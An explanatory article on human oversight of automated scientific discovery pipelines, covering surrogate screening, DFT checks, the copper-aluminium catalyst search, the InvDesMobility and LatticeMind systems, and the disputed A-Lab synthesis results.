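# Human oversight of automated scientific discovery pipelines

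## What is an automated discovery pipeline, and what does a scientist do in it?

An automated discovery pipeline is a sequence of automated steps that proposes candidates, filters them and tests those that remain. The candidates can be materials, drug molecules or, in recent systems that use language models, hypotheses. Scientists build these pipelines because they can make and measure only a small fraction of the possible candidates. For inorganic crystals, according to *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), experimenters have tested about a hundred thousand combinations and computers have simulated about ten million, while basic chemical rules allow roughly ten billion or more four-element compounds alone.

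A pipeline first runs cheap tests on every candidate, then saves its expensive tests for the few that remain. The main advantage of the expensive tests is higher *fidelity*, meaning how closely a test reproduces what would happen in the real system.

### The stages

People first have to set the goal, which is harder than it sounds because a search algorithm needs a score to maximize. *The future of self-driving laboratories* (Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues, 2024) uses climate change as an example. A team may care about the climate, and therefore about storing solar and wind power, and therefore about cheap and stable battery chemistries, but none of these can serve as the score for a campaign of experiments. The team has to pick a stand-in, such as a battery's short-term performance, and every later stage depends on that choice.

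Software then generates candidates. A common method in materials science is to take a known crystal structure and swap other elements into its sites, and each swap gives a new hypothetical compound. Other pipelines start from an existing database or from a generative model that proposes structures directly.

Fast screening shortens the list of candidates, usually with a *surrogate model*, a machine-learning model that learns from the results of a slower calculation or an experiment and then approximates them. Surrogates are orders of magnitude faster than the physics calculations they approximate but less accurate, so researchers mostly use them to choose which candidates to evaluate with the slower method.

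The slower method is usually *density functional theory* (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that calculates a material's energy and other properties from its electron density. DFT gives up some accuracy to reduce computation, and it is widely used. Riebesell and colleagues report that it has taken up to 45% of the core hours on Archer2, a British supercomputer.

What a materials scientist often wants from DFT is an answer to whether a compound would hold together or fall apart into something else. The calculation starts from the formation energy, the energy change when the elements combine:

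$$\Delta E_f = E - \sum_i n_i \mu_i$$

Here $E$ is the energy of the compound, $n_i$ is the amount of element $i$ in it, and $\mu_i$ is the energy of that element on its own. For barium titanate, BaTiO₃, one subtracts the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygens from $E$, then divides by five to get a value per atom. A negative result means that the compound has lower energy than its separate elements. The more important comparison is with other arrangements of the same atoms, which could have lower energy still.

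The *energy above the hull* measures how far a compound's energy lies above that of the most stable mix of competing compounds. A compound at zero is predicted to be stable. In an invented example, elements A and X form a known compound, AX, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a pipeline proposes A₃X. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of pure A and AX, half the atoms in each, with an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃X a formation energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV, or 50 meV, per atom above the hull. Although its formation energy is well below zero, A₃X could lower its energy by separating into A and AX.

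Chemists treat the number as a guide. The *Glossary of Terms* of the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, describes values above 200 meV per atom as very large and a sign that the compound may be impossible to make, but notes that this ceiling varies considerably between chemistries. The database's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* page explains that the calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and no pressure. Real furnaces don't operate under these conditions.

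In the experimental stage, which comes next, people or robots synthesise the material and then characterise it, for instance by X-ray diffraction, which gives information about how its atoms are arranged. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots perform them and software interprets the results. Interpretation should count as a separate stage, because instruments produce curves and images, and a person or a program still has to decide whether these show that the sample contains the intended material.

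The last step is to feed the results back to the start of the pipeline. In *active learning*, the algorithm uses the results so far to choose the calculation or experiment likely to be most useful next, so the surrogate improves in the areas that matter to the search. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, argue that developers should use laboratory successes and failures to revise even the data on which they first trained the underlying language model.

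### A copper catalyst, 2020

One early search went through all of these stages, and its published record makes it fairly easy to see who decided what. The groups of Edward Sargent, then at the University of Toronto, and Zachary Ulissi at Carnegie Mellon University wanted a better catalyst for using electricity to turn carbon dioxide into ethylene, a raw material for plastics. They looked for a copper alloy that would outperform copper, which was already the standard choice. Zhong, Tran and colleagues (2020) reported the result in *Accelerated discovery of CO2 electrocatalysts using active machine learning*, published in *Nature*.

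People made the first large decision, which was to judge catalysts by one number, the energy with which the surface binds carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide forms on the surface partway through the reaction. The catalyst is less active if it binds the molecule too weakly or too strongly, so a plot of activity against binding energy rises to a peak and then falls (chemists call it a volcano plot). The team calculated that the peak lay near −0.67 eV and made that the target. They also chose to search 244 copper-containing intermetallic compounds (ordered compounds of metals) from the Materials Project. From these the software enumerated 12,229 surfaces and 228,969 adsorption sites, the spots where a carbon monoxide molecule could attach.

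After that the loop ran by itself. The software calculated binding energies with DFT for a subset of the sites, trained a surrogate on the results, and predicted the energies at the other sites. It then ran DFT on the sites with predictions closest to −0.67 eV, added the results to the training data, and repeated the process. It stopped at about 4,000 DFT calculations. That is less than 2% of the search space, according to *Advancing how scientists use AI to accelerate energy science discovery*, an account from Northwestern University's Trienens Institute, which Sargent now directs.

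The loop found several copper alloys that met the criteria, four of them especially promising according to the University of Toronto's *Artificial intelligence helps researchers up-cycle waste carbon* (2020). To narrow the list, the researchers drew a map that placed similar sites close together and looked for the alloy with the most good sites and the widest variety of them, which was copper-aluminium. The software had been using a different criterion, but this one seems sensible to add because chemists have limited control over which sites a real surface will expose. The researchers also concluded from the map that the alloy should contain more copper than aluminium.

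The team then moved to the lab, where Sargent later said the first experiments had not worked out. They stayed with copper-aluminium anyway, because the calculations had predicted that almost every arrangement of the two metals would help in some way. The calculations therefore also influenced which failures the team was willing to put up with.

The yardstick in the laboratory was Faradaic efficiency, the share of the electrical current that goes into making the desired product. At the same current density, Zhong and colleagues measured:

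| Catalyst | Faradaic efficiency for ethylene |
|---|---|
| Pure copper | 35% |
| Copper with aluminium added at the surface | about 60% |
| Porous copper with very little aluminium (2–3% at the surface) | 53% |
| Porous copper-aluminium (about 10% at the surface) | 80% at best, 75% on average over 17 samples |

The experimenters made the porous version with hardly any aluminium as a control, to test whether the pores, rather than the alloy, explained the catalyst's performance. It appears that they partly did. Adding pores was the experimenters' idea, since the search had covered only composition and binding sites. A later version on a more water-repellent backing kept its efficiency above 80% at a somewhat lower current and ran for more than 100 hours.

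The work involved two loops. The loop between DFT and the surrogate was automatic, but researchers ran the one between the laboratory and the computer. Once microscopy showed which crystal faces the porous catalyst exposed, they went back to the model to find how much aluminium would suit those faces (about 12% for one and 4–12% for the other). According to the paper's list of contributions, ten authors discussed the machine-learning results.

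Sargent's group has since automated much of that second loop. According to the Trienens Institute, in a search for a propylene catalyst published in 2025, a robotic platform made and tested 300 compositions, and the researchers adjusted the model after each round.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A pipeline has some autonomy once it decides which task to do next based on what it has measured. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, gives the example of a robotic sample changer running at 100 cycles a second. If it follows a fixed script, it is highly automated but has no autonomy. By the same standard, the copper search had a little autonomy in 2020, though a bad choice of site could waste only computer time.

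The standard terms describe a person's role in the process. With a *human in the loop*, the process stops at set points until a person gives input. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches and can interrupt, but the process continues if they do nothing. Under full autonomy, it runs without human input or monitoring. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which concerns software agents, makes similar distinctions between a person approving every consequential action in advance, a person monitoring and intervening on exceptions, and an agent acting alone with occasional guidance.

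Authors use labels such as "human in the loop" and "full autonomy" inconsistently, so it is worth checking what each paper means by them. Le Houx's scale for large shared facilities, such as X-ray and neutron sources, runs from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system forms and tests hypotheses without human intervention. Le Houx considers level 5 an unacceptable operational risk at a shared national facility. At level 4, the system plans the whole campaign and the person can veto significant deviations. Le Houx calls this human in the loop, but for everything short of a significant deviation it sounds more like human on the loop. The meaning of "full" autonomy also varies. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a level of "full agentic discovery" at which a person still sets the broad direction and critically evaluates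 the results.

One proposal is to measure instead of label. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting the share of consequential decisions at which a human gate is mandatory:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

A pipeline with forty such decisions and four mandatory gates would score 0.1. The score is useful, but it treats all gates alike and doesn't measure whether the person at each gate knows enough to judge what they are reviewing.

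The phrase *scientist in the loop* adds the requirement that the person making the decision have expertise in the field. When researchers at the health system Providence used AutoDiscovery, a hypothesis-generating system from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers supplied the context. Developers now use the phrase freely. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a set of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, as "purpose-built" for a scientist in the loop. Nature Asia reported that when *Nature* published that work in May 2026, together with a paper on a similar system called Robin, both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop.

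### Steering, vetoing and verifying

The term "in the loop" covers at least three different jobs, so it doesn't specify what the scientist does.

Steering means deciding what the search should look for and where. The −0.67 eV target, the 244 starting compounds and the choice of copper-aluminium were all steering decisions. Nearly everything that Gottweis and colleagues list for Co-Scientist's users is also steering. Users set the goal, state constraints, suggest their own hypotheses and comment on the system's ideas. A scientist can steer well without having checked anything yet, but needs a sense of which questions are worth the effort.

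Vetoing means stopping a particular step before it happens, because it is dangerous, wasteful or irreversible. It matters most once software can act on the physical world. In the copper search, people carried out the experiments themselves, so there was no robot to stop. Autonomous laboratories do have robots, and the rules for trusting these laboratories tend to be about vetoing. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for such laboratories, would let a system move from having a human on the loop to a higher level of autonomy only after a run of incident-free operations, typically hundreds, and would automatically move it back down after a safety incident. This is a reasonable test of whether the robots are safe to leave alone, but not of whether the conclusions are right, since a laboratory could misread every sample for months without a spill.

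Verifying means checking whether a claim is true, using evidence that does not just repeat the reasoning behind it. DFT calculations checked the surrogate's predictions in the copper search, bench experiments checked the DFT predictions, and the low-aluminium control checked the team's explanation. Verification usually comes after the step being checked and takes longer than a veto, because someone has to go back to the data.

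People easily confuse the three jobs because one scientist may do all of them at the same screen. *OmniScientist* (2025), a proposed platform for human and AI researchers, lets people guide the system where its path branches, review draft papers and conclusions, and approve or reject outcomes. Rejecting a conclusion stops it, but someone who approves one may have verified it or may just have had no objection, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

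Some newer designs separate the jobs of steering and verification. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that the scientist steers between rounds of work by selecting, editing or replacing the next hypothesis. For verification, a separate "audit agent" traces a claim back to the analysis behind it and can rerun that analysis. The system also has an autonomous mode, in which it picks its own hypotheses without the scientist's steering, but the saved record of each step is still available for checking the results.

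Not every check needs a scientist. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends using conventional scientific software for routine operational checks, because it is cheaper than asking another language model, and accepting low-risk decisions automatically. People would still approve or veto safety-critical actions and make decisions that depend on scientific judgement, such as how to model the noise in a measurement while the experiment is still running.

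## Why do machine-learning predictions need checking by calculation and experiment?

A surrogate model can classify the great majority of candidates correctly and still produce a shortlist of mostly mistakes. This happens when good candidates are rare, because even a small error rate among the many bad ones adds up to more false leads than there are good candidates.

Take an invented example in which a pipeline starts with 1,000,000 candidates and 1% of them, or 10,000, are good. The surrogate passes 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones, which sounds respectable. So 9,000 good candidates get through, along with 49,500 of the 990,000 bad ones. Of the 58,500 survivors, only about 15% are good. This share is the surrogate's *precision*. If a fraction $\pi$ of the candidates is good, and a test passes a fraction $t$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones, then

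$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, $\pi$. If half of the candidates had been good, the same surrogate would have reached 95%. A precision of 15% is still fifteen times better than picking at random, so the surrogate is useful, but a team that tried to make every candidate on the surrogate's list would fail in more than five attempts out of six.

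Suppose a second, more accurate test passes 95% of the good candidates and 2% of the bad. If its errors are independent of the surrogate's, it keeps 8,550 good candidates and only 990 bad ones, and precision rises to about 90%. The search starts with odds of 1 good candidate to 99 bad. The surrogate multiplies those odds by 18 (90/5), and the second test multiplies them by another 47.5 (95/2).

Multiplying this way is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose 10% of the surrogate's false positives pass the second test every time because both tests rest on the same mistaken assumption. Then 4,950 bad candidates pass automatically, and so do 2% of the other 44,550. The final list has 8,550 good candidates and 5,841 bad ones, a precision of 59%. Running the second test again wouldn't help, and refining it would help only a little. Even if it made no other mistakes, the 4,950 would remain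 and precision would reach only about 65%.

### How accurate the surrogates are now

Real surrogates for crystal stability are much better than the invented one. The standard benchmark, Matbench Discovery, tests how well models predict which of about 215,000 hypothetical crystals lie on or below the hull of known compounds, as calculated with DFT. On the leaderboard that Riebesell and colleagues started, the best models in late November 2026 had a precision of 93–94% and an average error of about 17 meV per atom. M3GNet, a model from 2022, has a precision of 44% on the same test.

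About 15% of the crystals in the Matbench Discovery test are stable, which is a favorable base rate for the models. *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* reports that eSEN-30M-OAM, a model close to the leaders, passes 92.3% of the stable crystals and 1.3% of the unstable ones. At those rates, if only 1% of candidates were stable, about 42% of the crystals the model passed would be stable. If only 0.1% of candidates were stable, that share would fall below 7%. The pass rates could also change in a new pool, because they depend on how many candidates lie close to the hull.

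Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, call the region near the hull the "triangle of peril". In this region the model's average error is larger than the compound's distance from the threshold, so a typical error can make it predict that an unstable compound is stable. Hypothetical compounds are also most concentrated there. All the models they tested predicted more stable compounds than there were, one by 133%. They suspect that the training data are the cause, because the Materials Project contains an unusually high proportion of stable compounds.

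Teams can avoid many of these borderline cases by testing only the top of the ranking. When Riebesell and colleagues counted only the 10,000 crystals that a leading model of the time ranked as most stable, its precision rose from 77% to about 97%.

Ranking has a drawback of its own, though, which is that the highest scores tend to be overestimates. A predicted score is the true value plus an error, and a candidate can reach the top through a high true value or a lucky error. Most of those at the top have had some of both. If true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected true value of a candidate with prediction $p$ is

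$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(p - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average. With equal variances, a candidate predicted to be two units above average is really, on average, one unit above. Its rank was still informative, but half of its apparent advantage was error. (Statisticians call this the winner's curse.) Optimisers and generative models can make the problem worse, because they search for whatever the surrogate scores highly, including the places where it is most wrong. A fresh test removes this bias, provided that its errors did not influence the selection.

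### What DFT can't correct

DFT is the usual fresh test, and it catches the surrogate's own mistakes but not those the surrogate learned from DFT. If DFT wrongly places some family of compounds below the hull, a good surrogate will reproduce the error and the DFT calculation will confirm it. These are the false positives in the invented example that pass both tests every time. For the same reason, the 93–94% on Matbench Discovery measures agreement with DFT and is weak evidence of how many of the crystals anyone could make.

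Adding more surrogates doesn't solve this. *ILMlip* (2026), which presents a family of fast surrogates, reports that a committee of five similar models took five times the computation and gained only 0.009 in F1, a score out of 1 that combines precision with the share of stable crystals found. Presumably the five made mostly the same mistakes. Models with different designs share fewer mistakes, and those compared by Riebesell and colleagues were all wrong together on only about 4% of examples. But even if a committee's errors cancelled out perfectly, it would still only reproduce DFT's answer, including any error in it.

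Whether a compound lies below the hull can also depend on who did the calculation. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 predicted compounds that appear in more than one of three large DFT databases. Fourteen lie below the hull in one database and above it in another. For two titanium-platinum compounds, the databases differ by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one of the values must be wrong.

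Even a perfect hull would leave out the effect of temperature, because it compares energies at absolute zero. At high temperature, entropy favours more mixed arrangements. *Achieving a scalable machine learning workflow for crystal structure discovery* (Shiryaev, Jaffal and colleagues, 2026) describes a carbide of five metals for which simulations predicted separation into different carbides at 500 kelvin and a single uniform phase at 2,000 kelvin. Experimenters then made the single phase in an electric arc. A screen at absolute zero could easily have rejected it, so ignoring temperature can exclude good candidates as well as let bad ones through.

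The hull also doesn't show how quickly one structure turns into another. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite but lasts because its atoms can't rearrange at room temperature. A predicted compound can likewise fail to form even though its atoms would have a lower energy in the new structure.

The third omission, compositional disorder, may be the most important for new compounds. In a disordered crystal, atoms of different elements share the same kind of site, which might hold molybdenum in one place and iridium in another. *Dis-GEN* (2025), a paper on a generative model for such crystals, notes that disorder occurs in a wide range of synthesised inorganic materials. DFT needs a definite element at every position, so, as *LacMaterial* (2025) explains, researchers can't apply it directly to a disordered crystal, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially. *LacMaterial*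 worked around this by building large cells, generating 1,000 random arrangements for each candidate, keeping 50 and averaging their energies as estimated by a surrogate model. It then took negative total energies as a sign that the candidates were favourable, but almost any solid has a negative total energy.

Entropy favors disorder at furnace temperatures. If two elements share a site at random in equal amounts, the free energy at 1,000 °C falls by $k_B T \ln 2$, or about 76 meV per shared site. If half of a crystal's atoms are on such sites, the reduction is 38 meV per atom, and compounds listed as stable in databases are often stable by less than that.

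Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tested how much this matters by trying to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and examined the products by X-ray diffraction.

| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered structure of the same composition | 8 |
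| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Of the eight in the first row, three had already appeared in the literature, and by the team's strictest standard only three were new compounds. A model that estimates the chance of disorder from composition alone would have given a useful warning. Of the 14 targets it gave a chance above 50%, none formed as predicted and nine came out disordered. Two samples still lacked the predicted order after the week at 1,000 °C. The experiment can't show whether the ordered structure is unstable at that temperature or the atoms moved too slowly to reach it.

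Thirty-four compounds made by one method are too few to establish a general success rate, and results from other attempts have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. The successful group had stayed within one well-understood chemical family and chosen compounds far below the hull. Disorder is probably widespread among machine-proposed crystals too. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites predictions that most of the structures from GNoME, Google DeepMind's large search for stable crystals, are prone to it. Disorder is also central to the dispute over the compounds reported by A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory. Screening for whether a compound can be made would remove some of these candidates before anyone attempts synthesis.

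Published success rates are not enough to show that predictions are reliable. Shiryaev and colleagues found that few machine-learning studies test their predictions in the laboratory, and those that do seldom report failures. In studies that did report failures, they were not rare. Six of eight predicted ultra-hard compositions came out as mixtures, and four of six cobalt superalloys contained unwanted phases.

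### InvDesMobility: deciding which calculations to trust

Computing many useful properties takes a long chain of calculations rather than a single DFT result, and any step can go wrong without stopping the program. *InvDesMobility* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a discovery loop designed to address this problem. The loop searches for two-dimensional semiconductors with high carrier mobility, meaning that electrons, or the positively charged gaps they leave (holes), move easily through the material.

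The loop calculates mobility from this formula:

$$\mu = \frac{e\hbar^3 C}{k_B T\, m^* m_d\, E_1^2}$$

Here $e$, $\hbar$ and $k_B$ are physical constants, $T$ is the temperature, $C$ is the stiffness of the sheet, and $m^*$ and $m_d$ are effective masses, which describe how the carriers respond to forces. $E_1$ measures how far the relevant energy level shifts when the sheet stretches. Because the mobility is inversely proportional to $E_1^2$, a fit that gives half the true value of $E_1$ makes the mobility four times too high. A search for the highest mobilities will therefore tend to select bad fits, so the winner's curse also affects the DFT results.

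Li and colleagues began with 516 materials from a database. Each material has four channels (electrons and holes, each in two directions), and they calculated the mobility of each channel where they could. They judged 573 of the 2,064 channels, spread over 280 materials, reliable enough to learn from. They used the structures of these materials to train a generative model that proposes new materials, and the mobilities to train a surrogate model that ranks the proposals.

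In the first round, the generative model produced 100,000 structures. Removing duplicates left 11,298, and requiring right-angled crystal cells left 1,572. Surrogates predicted that 363 of these were semiconductors and that 354 of those had a negative formation energy. The formation-energy filter removed only nine structures, which is unsurprising because A₃X in the earlier hull example would also have passed it. A vibration check, which tests whether a structure would fall apart after a small disturbance, reduced the 354 to 15. Two more failed a repeat of the right-angle test, and the ranking surrogate picked 10 of the remaining 13 for DFT.

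The ranking surrogate's mobility predictions are typically off by a factor of nearly five. In a test on the starting materials, though, the tenth it ranked highest contained 8 of the 28 best materials, 2.9 times as many as expected by chance. Li and colleagues therefore use it only to decide what to calculate next, and never count its predictions as results.

For each chosen candidate, the software relaxes the structure with DFT, calculates the electronic bands, and stretches and compresses the sheet in small steps to fit $C$ and $E_1$. The evidence for each mobility must then meet fixed criteria that don't depend on the mobility's value. For the starting materials, at least seven of nine strain steps had to finish, the fits had to account for at least 98.5% of the variation, and the uncertainty in $E_1$ could not exceed 25%. Channels that fail stay in the record for anyone to inspect, but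 the surrogate doesn't train on them.

Only results that pass go back into the loop, and only after the round has ended. Over eight rounds, the loop generated 2.4 million structures and sent 102 to DFT. Of these, 98 calculations finished, and 41 materials had at least one channel that passed. Counted by channel, 86 of 390 usable numbers passed. If the loop had learned from every finished calculation, most of its new data would have come from results that its designers considered weak.

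Li and colleagues write that generated candidates face the same evidence standard as the starting materials, but their supplementary tables give looser thresholds for the candidates. Fits need to explain only 90% of the variation, and the uncertainty in $E_1$ can reach 50%, though some extra checks partly compensate. They also did not run the loop without the rules for comparison, so nobody knows how much the rules helped the search.

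Rules of this kind can miss problems, as the samarium compound Sm₂Se₂I₂ shows. It had the highest hole mobilities of the highlighted candidates, and all four of its channels passed. But the standard calculation leaves out magnetism and spin-orbit coupling (an interaction between an electron's spin and its motion), and treats tightly bound electrons crudely. These simplifications matter for samarium's electrons, and a clean fit doesn't show that the calculation suits the material. Li and colleagues ran a more suitable calculation of the compound's electronic bands as an example of follow-up and kept it provisionally, pending further checks. Its mobilities had nonetheless entered the feedback set, where the surrogate could learn from them.

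### LatticeMind: checking a calculation before it runs

Calculations also fail for more mundane reasons. A DFT project often has several stages, each needing a file from the one before, and a wrong file or an invented setting can ruin the result. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites one large database project in which 14.5% of workflows failed despite automatic error handling. LatticeMind is a research agent, an AI system that uses a language model and software tools to carry out research steps. It sets up DFT projects from plain-language requests.

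The agent draws up a "workflow contract" before it writes any input files. The contract lists the stages, the files each stage must use or produce, and the checks each must pass. Ordinary software, without a language model, then compares the finished project with the contract and the rules of the DFT program. It checks that every setting exists and has the right type of value, that required settings and files are present, that later stages use the saved results of earlier ones, and that the atomic structure meets some simple geometric limits. If a check fails, the agent gets the specific error and tries to repair it, up to three times in the main tests. The DFT run can't start until the checks pass, and in interactive use a person can also approve each run.

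LatticeMind reproduced the reference results in all 44 test cases with each of three language models. In 119 of the 132 runs, the first plan that passed the checks needed no repair, and in the other 13 it needed one repair. To find out which components were responsible for this success, Vegh and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component at a time. They ran 23 of the harder cases three times each with one small model.

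| Version | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0% |
| With the program's documentation | 1.4% |
| With documentation and contract | 58% |
| With checks that reject faulty projects as well | 79.7% |
| With repair before the run as well (full system) | 100% |
| Full system without the contract | 87% |
| Full system without the checks | 58% |
| Repair only after a failed DFT run | 71% |

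Removing the checks also disables the repairs, which need an error message to work from, so the drop from 100% to 58% reflects the loss of both. The comparison with the last row is the most useful in practice, because many current agents work by making repairs after a failure. That approach succeeded less often and used about twice as many tokens (units of text that the model processes) per successful result.

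The perfect score is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the team drew both the test cases and the checks partly from the same program's tutorials and documentation. The tests may therefore contain few errors that the checks don't cover. But LatticeMind also passed all 19 cases with a second DFT program, and it rebuilt the 23 input files for a solar-fuel catalyst study that was unlike any of the test cases, though experts had designed that study.

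Vegh and colleagues state that even with these checks, a person must still confirm that the answer stops changing as the numerical settings become finer, judge whether the physical approximation suits the material, and review the result. The samarium calculation would presumably have passed checks like LatticeMind's, since nothing was wrong with its files.

### Comparing the checks

A check is more useful when it costs less, covers more of the claim, and shares fewer errors with the steps before it. The usual checks differ in all three ways.

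| Check | Cost | Coverage | Independence from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second surrogate | Very low | Same question as the first | Low if both learned from DFT |
| Automatic check of input files | Very low | Setup errors only | High, but no evidence about the material |
| DFT | About 57 core-hours per material in one large dataset | Usually an ordered crystal at absolute zero | Partial, because the surrogate inherits DFT's errors |
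| Synthesis and X-ray diffraction | Hours to weeks of laboratory work | What forms under the chosen conditions | High, if the interpretation is sound |

A less accurate second test can be more useful than an accurate one if its errors are independent of the surrogate's. In the invented example, the accurate second test shared some of the surrogate's errors and reached a precision of 59%. A cruder test that passes 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad, five times the original rate of false alarms, would reach 62% if its errors were independent. This is a good reason to send a few candidates to the laboratory early, before spending the whole budget on better calculations.

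Experiments can also be inconclusive. Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether iron and cobalt were ordered in two of their samples, because these elements scatter X-rays almost identically. A failed synthesis is ambiguous too, since another method might have worked.

Checks in other fields differ greatly in how much effort they take and how much they cover. Computer-checked proofs can be checked especially well, because software can test every step of an argument with little effort and without relying on the system that proposed it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Materials science is in between, because calculations are easy to check but the material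 itself is slow to test.

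## What happened when an autonomous laboratory judged its own results?

An experiment is a strong check on a prediction only if someone interprets the result correctly. At the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, software did much of the interpreting. In a November 2023 paper, the lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 the developers corrected the paper, which now reports 36 successes from 57 targets and no longer presents the compounds as new to science.

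### How the A-Lab chose and made its targets

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, started from compounds in the Materials Project that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystal structures. Each had to lie on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. Software removed compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any whose composition appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive heating in air. The team chose the final targets from these based on which starting materials were readily available.

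To make such a compound, chemists mix powders that contain the right elements and heat them until they react. For each target, one model searched 33,343 published procedures for similar compounds and adapted their starting materials into up to five recipes. A second model suggested the temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.

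If the target made up no more than half of the product, an active-learning algorithm proposed new recipes. The algorithm assumes that solids react two at a time, and it prioritizes routes whose final step releases a lot of energy. For example, the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom when they combined into the target. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, whose final reaction would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose to 75%.

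### How software read the X-ray patterns

A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms. X-rays that reflect from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which satisfy

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The detector records a peak at each such angle (by convention, plots show $2\theta$). The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are in the layers, since atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. If a powder contains several compounds, their patterns lie on top of one another.

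In the A-Lab, a neural network first guessed which compounds were present. The team trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns of known structures with the same elements and of the target itself. A second program then checked the guess by *Rietveld refinement*. This method starts from an assumed list of crystal structures, calculates the pattern they would produce, and adjusts quantities such as the size of each crystal's repeating unit and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the fit is

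$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}} - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}}$$

Here $y_i^{\text{obs}}$ and $y_i^{\text{calc}}$ are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and the weights $w_i$ give noisier points less influence. Lower scores are better.

A low score means that the assumed structures can account for the pattern, but others might account for it equally well. The score also doesn't show whether a misfit is serious or harmless. A peak missing from the model may raise the score no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does, even though the missing peak could mean that the whole structure is wrong.

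The A-Lab's refinement program learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering $R_{wp}$. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That seems like narrow preparation for targets that together contained 33 elements.

Researchers took part in the judging. When the automatic fit was poor, they analysed the pattern by hand. If they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target, and counted it as a success if its basic structure and composition matched the target's.

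### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, began pointing out problems on social media within days of publication. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that he also wrote to *Nature*, which had published the paper. He later told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinements were at a "very beginner, completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied in December 2023 with new data supporting the results. Ceder agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

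Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full re-examination. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 compounds, including the original 41 and two that the A-Lab's staff later made by hand. They counted errors in the 36 that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes, meaning that the target compound made up more than half of the sample.

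| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correct identification of a compound that others had already reported | 3 |

Some compounds had several errors, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. Even that compound had appeared in a mineralogy journal before the A-Lab paper was published. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, all of them already known, and concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

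The largest group of errors affected two thirds of the 36. These errors arose because the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, so a known disordered compound can appear there as a new ordered one. Five of the A-Lab's products were probably disordered lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) describes a similar, later case involving Microsoft's MatterGen.

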